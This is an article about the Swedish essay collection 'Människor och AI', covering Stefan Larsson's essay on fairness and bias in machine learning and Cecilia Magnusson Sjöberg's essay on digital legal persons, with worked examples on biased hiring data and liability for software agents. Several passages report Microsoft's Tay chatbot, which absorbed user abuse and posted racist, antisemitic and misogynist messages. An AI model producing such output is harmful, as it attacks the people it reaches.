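# Människor och AI, the Swedish essay collection edited by Daniel Akenine and Jonas Stier (2018, revised 2019)

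## The book, its editors and its readers

*Människor och AI: En bok om artificiell intelligens och oss själva* ("Humans and AI: A book about artificial intelligence and ourselves") is a collection of short Swedish essays on what artificial intelligence (AI) may mean for people and society. Its editors are Daniel Akenine, the national technology officer of Microsoft in Sweden, and Jonas Stier, a sociologist. The essays can be read independently, and their writers come from law, technology, social research and other fields. Akenine and Stier published a sequel in 2023.

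Books on Demand published Akenine and Stier's *Människor och AI* as a 138-page paperback on 29 October 2018, according to the bookseller's record. Some descriptions date the book to 2019, the year of a revised edition. Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg, a legal scholar at Stockholm University who contributed an essay, cites that edition in her *List of publications* (2025), so anyone who starts from her entry will naturally make the same mistake. It is unclear what the editors changed between the two editions.

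Akenine and Stier edited the book, which collects essays by different writers, though booksellers list them where an author's name usually goes. The Lund University record of *Sjyst AI och normativ design* (2018) ("Fair AI and normative design"), an essay in the book by the legal sociologist Stefan Larsson, lists both men as *red.*, the Swedish abbreviation for editors, and Larsson himself calls the volume an anthology. A view quoted from his essay is therefore his own, and is not evidence of what Akenine, Microsoft's technology officer, thinks or of what the other contributors would accept.

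### The editors

Akenine, born in 1974, studied engineering physics, economics and law at Lund University. He then joined a research group at Karolinska Institutet, the medical university in Stockholm, that worked on mathematical models of the human brain. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech talk* (2023) describes him as a physicist and former neuroscientist. He later left research. During a period at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, he built one of the first services for anonymous internet use, and at the stock exchange company Nasdaq he developed a cryptographic method for detecting tampering with digital logs.

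Microsoft made Akenine its national technology officer in Sweden in 2008. DatacenterDynamics' short profile *Daniel Akenine* describes his work as focused on the long-term impact of technology on social and economic development, which is close to the subject of the book. The Swedish government appointed him to its digitalisation council in July 2019, after the first edition was published, and he served until 2023.

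Akenine had already been writing for the public for some years. His thriller *11 Grams of Truth* (2014) follows a man who uses large data sets, psychology and machine learning to steer the world towards a future he has chosen. In his lecture slides *AI, kvantdatorer och teknikförstärkta människor* ("AI, quantum computers and technology-enhanced humans"), Akenine lists among his occupations chairing Sweden's association of IT architects, teaching about digitalisation at KTH, and writing novels and non-fiction part-time. He also co-founded addAI.org.

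According to Mälardalen University's *Professor's portrait* (2022), Stier began as a lecturer in sociology at Växjö and defended a doctoral thesis on identity and migration in 1998. He moved to Mälardalen in 2004 and became a professor in 2012. When the book appeared, he was at Dalarna University, where he was head of research and professor of intercultural studies from 2016 to 2020. He returned to Mälardalen in 2020 as professor of social work. The research interests he gives in the portrait are mostly social-psychological (identity, participation, communication between cultures, extremism), and he lists the effect of new technology on people and organisations last.

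His formal tie to AI research is more recent. Mälardalen University's *Research fellows AI and Society 2025* lists him as an associate fellow, one of about twenty. The university's *AI and Society* describes the initiative's three tracks: working life, which includes professions and power relations at work; society, which includes democracy and inequality; and culture, which includes norms and belief systems. A sociologist would have brought largely the same questions to an essay collection in 2018, but the fellowship came years later and cannot explain how the book took shape.

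### What the book contains

The publisher describes the book as free-standing essays by lawyers, architects, sociologists, technologists, researchers and futures analysts, who reflect on what developments in AI could mean "för oss alla" (for all of us). The publisher does not specify what kind of architects these are, but the word may well refer to people who design computer systems, since Akenine chaired the IT architects' association.

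Neither the bookseller's page nor the e-book listing, BookBeat's *Människor och AI*, includes a table of contents. Two essay titles are on record:

- "Sjyst AI och normativ design", by Stefan Larsson, chapter 12, pages 105–114 of the 2018 book. Larsson asks whose norms a learning system should follow.
- "Digitala personer – en ny rättsfigur" ("Digital persons: a new legal entity"), by Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg, pages 65–79 of the revised edition. Her title concerns a possible new kind of legal person.

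It is uncertain whether Magnusson Sjöberg's essay was already in the first edition. The publisher's 2018 text mentions lawyers in the plural, which would fit, but this could refer to Larsson, who also trained in law, and another contributor.

Eleven chapters come before Larsson's and occupy at most 104 pages, so the average essay is about nine pages long. Another 24 pages follow his chapter, enough for two or three more essays of that length. Footnotes are numbered continuously through the book, and his first is number 66, so the earlier chapters have 65 notes between them, fewer than two for every three pages. Larsson's chapter has seven notes in ten pages and a list of references at the end.

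He also mentions in passing that several of the essays use the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it. Within hours it was posting racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. One of the book's editors is a Microsoft officer, so the repeated mention of a Microsoft failure is slight evidence that the book is not company publicity, though it does not show how the other contributors used the example.

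The two essays come to 25 pages. If the revised edition is about as long as the first, more than four fifths of the book remains unseen, and even the titles of the other essays are unknown. Any account of what the book argues about AI therefore covers the views of only one or two contributors.

The word "ourselves" in the subtitle suggests that the book discusses identity. Stier had worked on identity for two decades, so an essay by him would be the natural place to look, but no essay by him or Akenine in the 2018 book is on record. (The publisher of the sequel, *Människor och AI fem år senare*, lists both among its nine writers.) Larsson touches on the subject, although he writes about society rather than the self. In his account, machines that learn from human habits, images and language reproduce the social structures already present in them, and may strengthen them. On that reading, the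 machines reflect how people have treated one another. This idea is narrower than the subtitle seems to promise, because it leaves out how living with such machines might change a person's sense of who they are.

### Machine learning, training data and bias

Understanding the Tay episode and Larsson's essay requires some idea of how a machine can learn. In ordinary programming, a person writes down the rules, such as refusing a loan if the applicant's income is below a certain sum. In machine learning, the software finds patterns in examples instead. *AI nästa steg* ("AI: the next step"), a report from the Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier) in Stockholm, introduces machine learning with the example of a search engine. Someone misspells a word, Google suggests another spelling, and the person clicks on it. Each click is further evidence of what people mean when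 they type that string of letters. With enough clicks, Google can improve its suggestions without an employee having to anticipate every misspelling.

The examples are called training data. One of the uses Larsson has in mind is predicting who will repay a loan. A bank gathers records of past borrowers, each with facts about the person and whether they repaid. The software makes a prediction for each record, compares it with what happened, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the next round of predictions less wrong. After many rounds, the bank enters a new applicant's details and the software returns a probability of repayment. Everything it has learned about lending comes from the records. Larsson calls this the conservative side of machine learning, because the method needs a "golden standard", a database that defines the correct decisions to learn from, and such databases are records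 of the past.

Bias here means a systematic skew in data or decisions that disadvantages a group. Suppose the bank trains its software to imitate its loan officers, who for years turned down most applicants from one part of town. The software will learn to associate addresses there with refusal and will reject those applicants too, even though nobody wrote a rule about addresses. Deleting the addresses may not help much if some other fact about the applicants, such as the school they attended, correlates with address. In this example the officers are at fault. Larsson spends most of his essay on a harder case, in which the records accurately describe an unequal society.

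Unlike the bank's system, Tay was also trained on whatever strangers sent it after its release. This made matters worse, because some of them taught it to be abusive.

### The Swedish discussion of 2017 to 2019

Swedes interested in AI had plenty to read in these years. *Life 3.0*, by Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came out in Swedish in 2017 as *Liv 3.0*, with a subtitle about being human in the age of artificial intelligence. Andersson's *Stimulerande resesällskap på väg in i AI-åldern* (2018) ("Stimulating company on the road into the AI age") reviewed it over four pages in the economists' journal *Ekonomisk Debatt*. The government published a national AI strategy in May 2018. A year earlier, Anders Ekholm (2017), deputy head of the Institute for Futures Studies, had written an essay to start a discussion about how people and machines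 should divide the work, adding that nobody could know how it would turn out. The association of Swedish municipalities and regions funded the essay.

The most common worry was about work. *Mänskligare maskiner* ("More human machines", 2019), which the journalist Katrine Marçal wrote for the think tank Arena Idé, explains why. Earlier machines replaced jobs within a single sector, and people could move to jobs elsewhere in the economy. The fear is that robots and algorithms can be used almost everywhere, which leaves fewer places to move to. Marçal reports this with some irony ("so they say") and describes the "fourth industrial revolution" as something people claim to be living through.

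Others also shared Akenine and Stier's interest in "ourselves". Arbetets museum's *Dokumentation 10 okt 2017* (2023) records a seminar on everyday automation and social robots at the museum of work in Norrköping. Trade unionists and upper secondary technology pupils took part alongside people from universities, companies and museums. The seminar was part of a series held to prepare two exhibitions, one there and one at the museum of technology in Stockholm. The organisers wanted school pupils, colleagues and families to discuss how automation might affect work, daily life and "synen på oss själva" (how we see ourselves). In early 2018 the magazine Axess (2018) published a theme issue on "the robot society" and asked whether people would start to treat robots as humans or come to see humans as robots.

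Like *Människor och AI*, *Livet med AI* ("Life with AI") is a set of essays that can be read in any order. It comes from the research funder Stiftelsen för Strategisk Forskning (the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research) and has an opinion survey by the polling company Novus at the back. Akenine and Stier published their book through Books on Demand, which prints copies as orders come in and which many writers use to self-publish. The Australian bookseller Readings attaches a standard warning to their book that it may be self-published and that the shop cannot guarantee its quality.

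### The intended reader

The book seems to be meant for general readers rather than specialists. It is short, most of its essays take perhaps twenty minutes to read, and it has few notes. The publisher addresses "all of us", and when Stier was asked in 2022 what drives his research, he mentioned reaching groups in the whole community. Still, the intended reader has some education. Larsson mentions Hammurabi's laws, Plato, Roman law, Nietzsche, Weber and Durkheim in a single sentence without introducing any of them. He does explain what a biased database is and why it matters, so he seems to have expected readers to know more about the history of ideas than about computing.

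A web search for reviews of the 2018 book finds none.

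## Stefan Larsson's essay on fairness in machine learning

When Larsson wrote "Sjyst AI och normativ design", he was a docent (roughly an associate professor) in technology and social change at Lund University and ran a programme on the digital society at the think tank Fores. According to Internet Policy Review's *Stefan Larsson*, he now leads a research group at Lund on the social and legal effects of AI. His essay begins with the word *sjyst*, everyday Swedish for fair or decent. He points out that the older spelling, *juste*, shows its connection to the Latin *ius*, law. He thinks every society has to keep working out what counts as fair, and that a large change in technology can reopen the question by shifting power between groups, as printing and industrialisation did.

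Machine learning raises the question of fairness again, in a difficult form, because many of the uses Larsson lists are predictions. A bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, an insurer wants to predict how long someone will live, and a police force wants to predict where officers will be needed. An applicant who disputes a refusal may be unable to point to an error about the past, because the disagreement is about something that has not happened. The dispute is even harder to settle because the bank never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid. Larsson asks, without answering, how anyone can act fairly in such a dispute and how much explanation people need before they can trust a forecast.

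### Accurate data about an unequal society

In his central argument, Larsson says that societies are unequal and that data about people record this inequality. A biased database can therefore be "deskriptivt korrekt" (descriptively correct), meaning that it describes society as it is. A system that learns from the database makes decisions that affect the same society, so it repeats and spreads the inequality and may strengthen it. The system's designers therefore have to decide whether to contribute to the inequality or counteract it.

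Larsson argues that designers who reproduce discrimination may deserve blame for failing to prevent it, while those who counteract it have to say what the right balance would be and consider the later effects of the correction. He concludes that many applications cannot be neutral. He uses the term "normative design" to mean that designing a system involves taking a stand on which norms should apply, even if its makers would rather not.

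Larsson says little about how a system strengthens an inequality it has learned from data. One way is through feedback. *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies to which he also contributed, describes a public system that assessed jobseekers' chances of returning to work. Critics said that it disadvantaged women and older people. A later study found that it made counselling more efficient but steered money towards the "middle group" of jobseekers. If employers prefer younger men, a forecast that an older woman will struggle to find a job may well be accurate, and spending less on helping her will make it even harder for her to find one.

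A hiring example, which does not come from the essay, shows the choice a designer faces. Suppose an employer hired 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. If the next 200 applicants are split the same way, a system that copies this record will select 60 from the first group and 30 from the second. Another system selects 45 from each. Both fill 90 jobs, but the system that selects equally gives 15 more of them to the second group.

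Which system is fairer depends on facts that the hiring record does not contain. If each group had 45 qualified applicants and the employer was prejudiced, the first system hires 15 unqualified people from the first group and turns away 15 qualified people from the second. In the harder case that Larsson has in mind, the employer judged everyone correctly, and the second group had fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools. The second system then turns away 15 qualified people. Someone might still defend it as a way of making up for the schools, but that is a view about what employers owe to people whom others have treated badly, and hiring data cannot settle it.

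The same numbers illustrate a second way a system can strengthen a pattern. Software that uses only each applicant's group and always gives the most probable answer will accept everyone from the first group, because the employer hired 60 per cent of them, and reject everyone from the second. This matches the employer's decision in 130 of the 200 past cases, and no other rule based on group alone does better. However, it turns a two-to-one gap in hiring rates into a total one. Real systems use more information about each applicant, so the effect is usually milder, but a designer who cares only about the number of correct predictions can unintentionally widen a gap.

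### "Just a platform"

Companies that run digital services have often tried to avoid the choice by saying that they are just a platform. Larsson takes this defence seriously because it lets a company stay out of extremely difficult decisions that are bound to cause conflict, and leave its technical experts to make the system work as well as possible. The defence has some merit, since engineers are not elected to decide what equality requires.

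Larsson argues that a company that does not look for unethical consequences has made a bad risk assessment. It may end up with a system that discriminates or does not work as intended. He mentions sentencing tools that may lengthen prison terms on irrelevant grounds, and medical systems and self-driving vehicles that may kill people. He wants engineering courses on AI to cover responsibility for such effects.

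This reply should persuade even a company with no interest in justice, but it does not fully support Larsson's conclusion. A company could investigate the consequences thoroughly, find that its system will reproduce an existing inequality, and release it anyway because the legal and commercial risks are small. The objection to that company has to be moral, and the essay offers no principle for deciding when a designer must counteract an inequality. Larsson admits that the answer is seldom obvious.

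### Whose norms should a system learn?

*Ethically Aligned Design*, a report by the engineers' association IEEE, suggests that people will expect machines acting in a human community to follow its social and moral norms, so the first task is to identify them. Larsson agrees, and asks which norms those should be. Groups that encourage violence also have norms, and a machine can learn from them just as easily. His example is Microsoft's abusive chatbot Tay, which in a sense did adapt to the community around it. He is fairly mild about the episode and supposes that it taught developers something about filtering language.

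Larsson thinks that turning from social norms to the law helps a designer less than one might expect, even though statutes are written down and social norms mostly are not. Drivers' ideas of right and wrong in traffic are far from a direct translation of the traffic rules. Some statutes have almost no content until courts have applied them. Understanding what a law means in practice also requires knowing who may complain, who judges and what follows from the judgment. This is probably the most useful part of the essay for a technical reader, who could easily assume that a machine with access to the statutes would know what the law requires.

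Content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove, shows the problem on a large scale. When Larsson wrote, Facebook had more than two billion users and moderated posts using human reviewers, user reports and AI tools. People were uploading 400 to 500 hours of material to YouTube every minute. Larsson observes that Facebook's users do not form one community and that they disagree about nudity, what counts as hateful propaganda and even what counts as factual knowledge.

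Larsson (2018) gives more concrete examples in a longer chapter from the same year, *Sju nyanser av transparens* ("Seven shades of transparency"). He describes how protests over breastfeeding photographs led Facebook to develop detailed internal rules on how much of a breast a picture may show and how old the baby may look. Facebook also removed posts with Nick Ut's photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl burned by napalm, including one that was part of a Norwegian journalist's article on photographs that changed history. The company probably had sensible rules about naked children and images of suffering, but they did not account for the photograph's historical standing.

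The chapter also describes a success at Facebook, which reported taking down 754 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2018. AI had found 99.6 per cent of them before any user reported them. Hardly anyone defends fake accounts, so the contrast with the photographs suggests that automation handles large numbers well enough when people agree on the norm, and that much of the difficulty in moderation comes from their disagreement.

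### Testing the claim with arithmetic

Larsson makes his case against neutrality entirely in words. The year before, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova had published a mathematical result that bears on it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) concerns tools that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, such as COMPAS, which some American courts use. For any group of people, the following identity holds:

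FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who will in fact reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

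Counting people in two groups of 100 shows why it holds. The groups have different base rates, but the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of these) | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged (20% of all flags) | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

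Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

A designer can remove this difference, but only by creating another. Flagging 16 harmless people in the second group instead of 4 would make both false positive rates 0.20, but half the flags in the second group would then be wrong, and nobody in the first group would be better off. The designer could instead lower the first group's rate to 0.05 while keeping its flags reliable, but the tool would then miss 40 of that group's 50 reoffenders.

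So when base rates differ and a tool produces both false positives and false negatives, it cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups. Anyone who claims that such a tool treats the groups equally has to say in which respect. This supports Larsson and makes the "just a platform" defence look weaker, because choosing which measure to equalise is not a technical choice, even when technical experts make it.

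The identity is not a reason to prefer one measure over another. A judge may care most about how reliable a flag is, while a defendant who would not have reoffended will care about the false positive rate. Both positions are reasonable. The consequences of being flagged also matter, because extra support is easier to justify than a longer sentence. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, so the identity does not show that neutrality is impossible in every case.

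Larsson's claim is also somewhat different, because it does not depend on the mathematics. A tool that predicted perfectly would have no false positives or false negatives in any group, which would remove the conflict between the measures but not the problem he describes. A bank that knew exactly who would repay could still refuse one group far more often than another because its members were poorer, and this would help to keep them poor.

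The base rate itself can be wrong. The philosopher Karim Jebari points out in his chapter of the FEPS book that COMPAS learns from people the legal system caught, so those who reoffend without getting caught do not count as reoffenders. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its measured p will be too high relative to the other's. Jebari also has an objection that adjusting error rates would not answer. He argues that fining a motorist for driving a car model statistically associated with speeding would be wrong even if the statistics were excellent, because a public decision needs reasons that concern the individual case.

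Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems in practice. Its Smart Check system was meant to find errors and possible fraud in welfare applications, and the city spent considerable time and money trying to make it fair. According to the privacy specialist Ivana Bartoletti, writing in the same FEPS book, the city followed emerging best practice and tested the system on live applications. The results were neither reliably fair nor clearly effective, and the city abandoned the project. Bartoletti attributes part of the failure to the many incompatible measures of fairness. Larsson does not discuss the option of leaving such a system unused. This leaves decisions to caseworkers, who have prejudices of their own, but sometimes it will be the best choice.

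### From principles to the AI Act

Near the end of the essay, Larsson writes that principles are worth nothing without a developed process for applying them. He draws this from the history of law, in which the meaning of justice has kept changing with cultures, markets and technologies. He does not describe what the process for AI should be. In *AI i EU* ("AI in the EU") (Larsson, 2020), he made a similar complaint about the ethical guidelines that a 52-member expert group had written for the European Commission. He thought such guidelines took positions on norms but were generally weak on procedure, and that it was often unclear how anyone was supposed to carry them out.

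The European Union's AI Act of 2024 supplies some of the missing procedure. It divides the duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment and credit-scoring software, between providers and deployers. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must examine the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce that bias, and document the system. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using such a system.

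In the hiring example, the software company would have to investigate the gap between 60 and 30, and the employer would have to supervise how the system worked in use. The Act does not specify whether the answer should be 45 from each group. Bartoletti regards it as a preliminary framework for letting products onto the market, with the older laws on equality and privacy still the essential ones. This is probably right for a rejected applicant. The Act adds a more precise answer to a question that Larsson had mostly directed at "the one who designs".

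These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If there is no further delay, the rules closest to Larsson's subject will take effect more than nine years after his essay came out.

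The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) had argued against such a delay, saying that the rules are too rigid and that lawmakers need ways to track their effects and change course. Larsson's recent work identifies almost the opposite problem. *Flexibly unpredictable?* (Larsson, 2025) emphasises that the Act puts off some normative questions by widening the Commission's mandate or asking others to develop standards. *Implications of regulating a moving target* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2026) concludes that this flexibility makes the law less predictable and shifts power to the Commission and the standards organisations.

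Both criticisms could be correct, since a law can have a rigid structure and still leave its most important details open. But there is some tension with what Larsson wrote in 2018, when he wanted a continuing process because fairness keeps changing. A process that can change the rules always makes them somewhat less predictable. His later objection makes most sense as an objection to who controls the process. In 2018 he worried about designers who make normative choices while denying it, and a standards committee could do the same.

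### Developers' published rules

The companies behind the leading chatbots now acknowledge that they have norms. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude, to describe how their models should behave. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then those from users. Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026 and relies more on explaining its reasons and developing the model's judgement than on fixed rules.

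Both companies want their models to be even-handed on contested political questions. Larsson would presumably call this a norm like any other. Somebody has to decide which questions are contested and which have a right answer, and people who disagree with that decision will not find the result even-handed. Still, readers can see and criticise the rules, which nobody could do with Tay.

The documents are weaker on his legal questions of who may complain, who judges and what happens as a result. The company writes the rules, trains the model to follow them and largely decides for itself whether it has succeeded.

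### The Swedish AI Commission

On 7 December 2023 the Swedish government decided to appoint an AI Commission to propose ways of strengthening the development and use of AI in the country. Lund University criticised the commission's roadmap in *Yttrande över SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), which names Larsson only as the contact person. Members of a coordination group for the network AI Lund drafted the response, and the views in it are the university's. Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum, not Larsson, wrote *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero* (2024), the sharpest-sounding criticism to come out of Lund.

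Lund University's response has much in common with his essay. The university supported more coordination and more money for research, but objected that the commission never clearly defined AI and seemed to assume that everything improves when people do it with AI. It found little detailed evidence in the roadmap for the benefits of such extensive use, and recommended studying how the systems already in public service had performed. It also noted that the commission treated technology as something to research, but laws, standards and ethics as things that one simply "produces", on an unclear basis of knowledge. The university saw the challenge as how to regulate AI, and thought technical expertise alone would not necessarily provide the answer.

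## Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg's essay on digital persons in law

Larsson holds the designers of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects, while Magnusson Sjöberg asks in "Digitala personer – en ny rättsfigur" whether the law might one day give some of the systems themselves rights and duties. According to Stockholm University's page *Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg*, she is professor of law and information technology there and wrote her 1992 doctoral thesis on legal automation, mainly in public administration. The publications she lists from the late 1980s include reports on an attempt to build knowledge-based systems for Swedish social insurance.

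She published the essay in several versions, including one in a Swedish festschrift in 2019 and an English chapter, *The Digital Person – A New Legal Entity?*, published by Springer in 2020. She describes the English chapter as a reworking of her contribution to *Människor och AI*. The account of her reasons and answer given here is based on that chapter's abstract and its editors' introduction, so the Swedish essay may differ in detail. She consulted one of the chapter's references, a news article about a robot handling income support in the town of Trelleborg, on 19 September 2018. This was less than six weeks before the first edition of *Människor och AI* appeared, which makes it a little more likely that the first edition included her essay.

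### What a legal person is

Swedish law recognises two kinds of person. Natural persons are human beings, and legal persons are other entities that can hold rights, take on debts, sue and be sued. Lehrberg's examples of legal persons in *AI as Juristic Person* include public authorities, companies, foundations and the estates of dead people.

When a limited company buys a van, the company owns the van and owes the price. If it fails to pay, the seller sues the company, and the shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. A company cannot sign anything itself, so its board or chief executive acts for it. A legal person can also have some rights without having others. A company, for example, can own a building but cannot vote or marry. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person largely so that nobody could own it.

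Swedish law treats a computer, like a self-driving car, as a thing rather than a legal person, so it can be owned but cannot have debts.

### Her question and her answer

Magnusson Sjöberg's English chapter appears in *Legal tech and the new sharing economy* (Corrales Compagnucci, Forgó and colleagues, 2020). The book's contents list shows that she organised the chapter around three questions: whether we already have encoded law governed by algorithms, whether robots can help to administer justice, and whether a new legal entity, the digital person, is needed.

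She raises the last question because the law may have a gap. Corrales Compagnucci, Kono and Teramoto (2024), in *Legal Aspects of Decentralized and Platform-Driven Economies*, summarise the risk as a dysfunctional legal society in which no legal entity can take the role of the subject, the one who holds the right or owes the duty. Magnusson Sjöberg sees the problem in liability for self-driving cars, in pricing algorithms and in the profiling of consumers. Competition law, for example, forbids companies to agree on prices, but two shops' pricing programs might each learn that undercutting the other is unprofitable, and then it is hard to say who agreed to anything.

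The abstract gives a more specific scenario, in which an intelligent agent carries out a transaction that the law does not recognise as valid because the agent is neither a natural nor a legal person. Magnusson Sjöberg warns that people and organisations may suffer legal losses if society stays passive. She also thinks that machine learning endangers established principles of openness and transparency. Magnusson Sjöberg (2021) distinguishes openness from transparency in a later chapter, *Legal AI from a Privacy Point of View*. An organisation may be committed to openness and still not be transparent, because people's rights of access are too weak or nobody has put them into practice.

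Her answer is a tentative yes. She wants to introduce the digital person as a concept that the legal system could eventually adopt under certain circumstances. A digital person might then have legal capacity, with rights and responsibilities. It would be "a constellation of algorithms" with a basic algorithmic identity that could be specified further for different purposes. The idea is abstract, but it addresses a real difficulty. A company keeps its registration number when its staff change, but a program may change every week and run in a thousand copies, and a creditor needs to know which version or copy owes the money. A registered core with one profile for buying goods and another for driving might solve part of this problem. It is unclear how much of the code could change before the core became a different person.

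Papakonstantinou and De Hert (2018) had the same idea at about the same time. In *Structuring modern life running on software*, they proposed adding a "digital person" to the natural and the legal person, arguing that software has become more than property. Bodnariuc (2026), in *Digital Person as Legal Fiction Under the AI Act, GDPR, and eIDAS*, uses the term differently, for the composite of credentials, data traces and profiles through which the law deals with a human being.

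### Are contracts made by computers valid?

Magnusson Sjöberg's scenario of the invalid transaction is probably her weakest argument, at least for ordinary automated trade. Companies have let computers exchange orders and acceptances for decades, and Lehrberg describes how a Swedish government committee dealt with the question in 1996. It considered three solutions:

- The law could presume that the company behind the computer wants to be bound by what the computer sends.
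- It could treat the computer by analogy with an agent who has authority to act for someone else.
- It could accept that the exchange of messages creates a contract, whatever anyone wanted.

The committee chose the last of these. It rejected the presumption because nobody's will could be as detailed as the automated routines, and the analogy because a computer has no legal personality. Lehrberg prefers the presumption. He points out that people are bound by contracts they have not read, so it is enough that someone wants the computer to make offers according to its programming. On either view, the contract is valid without a digital person.

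He does see a problem with rules that depend on good or bad faith. A party who makes a mistake can sometimes escape a contract if the other side noticed it, but when two computers trade, there may be nobody to notice.

### Who pays for a bad contract?

Suppose a hotel uses a software agent to buy supplies. The hotel needs 1,000 towels, but the agent misreads the stock records and orders 5,000 at 100 kronor each. The supplier's computer accepts the order, and the towels arrive. The 4,000 surplus towels cost 400,000 kronor and resell for only 200,000, so somebody has to bear a loss of 200,000.

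If the owner is liable, the hotel owes the supplier the full 500,000 kronor and bears the loss, since it chose to use the agent and could have set a spending limit.

If the agent's maker is liable for a defective product, the hotel still pays the supplier but then claims 200,000 from the maker. The hotel has to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If the hotel's own records were badly kept and the agent worked as promised, the claim will probably fail.

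Now suppose the agent is a legal person, buys the towels in its own name and sells the hotel the 1,000 it needs. The agent owes the supplier 500,000. It gets 100,000 from the hotel and 200,000 from the resale, so it is 200,000 short. If the hotel put 150,000 into a fund for the agent when registering it, the supplier receives that money and loses the remaining 50,000. If the agent has full insurance instead, the insurer covers the shortfall, and the hotel or the maker pays the premiums.

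| Rule | Who bears the 200,000 kronor |
|---|---|
| Owner liable | Hotel 200,000 |
| Maker liable, and the hotel proves a defect | Maker 200,000 |
| Agent liable, with a fund of 150,000 | Hotel 150,000 (through the fund), supplier 50,000 |
| Agent liable, with full insurance | Insurer 200,000 |

Making the agent a legal person adds no money to pay claims. If the agent has only the fund, the hotel's loss is capped and the rest falls on a supplier who had no control over the agent. A careful supplier would ask the hotel for a guarantee, which would make the hotel liable again. The insurance protects the supplier better, but the hotel could take out the same policy in its own name. Limited companies can also leave creditors unpaid, and the law accepts this because limited liability encourages people to invest. Anyone who wants digital persons for commercial reasons needs to show a comparable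 benefit.

Teubner (2018), in *The Status of Autonomous Software Agents in Private Law*, argued for a new legal status for such software, between a tool and a full person. In his post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2018), he suggests treating algorithms as agents of a principal where they act as clearly defined actors, as the towel buyer does. The software could then conclude contracts much as an employee does, and the hotel would be bound by them. Where many algorithms are so interconnected that nobody can single one out, he wants the law to define a risk pool to deal with the damage collectively.

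The practical case for personhood is stronger when there is no owner. Lehrberg imagines a self-driving taxi that keeps collecting fares and paying for its own charging and repairs after its owner has died without heirs or papers. The state could seize it, but if such taxis became numerous and useful, the state might prefer to register them as limited legal persons, tax them and let them make only the contracts their business requires.

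### The dispute over "electronic persons"

By the time the book appeared, Europe had been debating this for more than a year. In February 2017 the European Parliament (2017) adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to study possible liability rules for robots. The options included compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund. The last option was to create, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

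Parliament's request was more cautious than much of the reaction to it suggested. It created no law, and the same resolution held that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human. Parliament also thought that the more autonomous a robot was, and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer should be. Its description of a smart robot included at least a minor physical support, so a program that only buys towels would have been unlikely to qualify. Magnusson Sjöberg's constellation of algorithms is a broader idea in that respect, because it needs no body.

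The French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter against the proposal in spring 2018. More than 150 experts had signed it when Cuddy (2018) reported on it in April in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. By 8 June it had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories rejected the claim that it was impossible to prove who was liable for the acts of self-learning machines, and thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do.

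Gizmodo quoted their two main legal arguments. The first was that a robot with the status of a natural person would have human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the human rights of people. The second was that a robot could not have the status of a company, because human beings represent and direct a company.

The human rights argument is a weak objection to the proposal, which did not require giving robots the status of natural persons. The sociologist James Hughes called the argument circular and thought that future robots might deserve rights. The comparison with companies is a stronger objection. The law could appoint a human to represent a robot, as it does for a river, but someone would still have to be responsible for what the robot did, and it would be simpler to make that person liable from the start.

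Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics who had not signed, raised what seems to me the most practical objection.

She told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. In the towel example, a maker that can let the agent's fund cover the losses has less reason to test the agent. She also did not think unpredictable behaviour was new, since a cat makes autonomous decisions too and nobody holds it legally responsible. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was pleased that governments were considering the idea but wanted them to take their time. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere thought no existing robot came close to being a person, but he still favoured laying the legal groundwork early.

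Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2024) find in *AI as Legal Persons* that lawmakers, particularly in the EU, generally resist legal personhood for AI, and that courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation.

### European liability law in 2026

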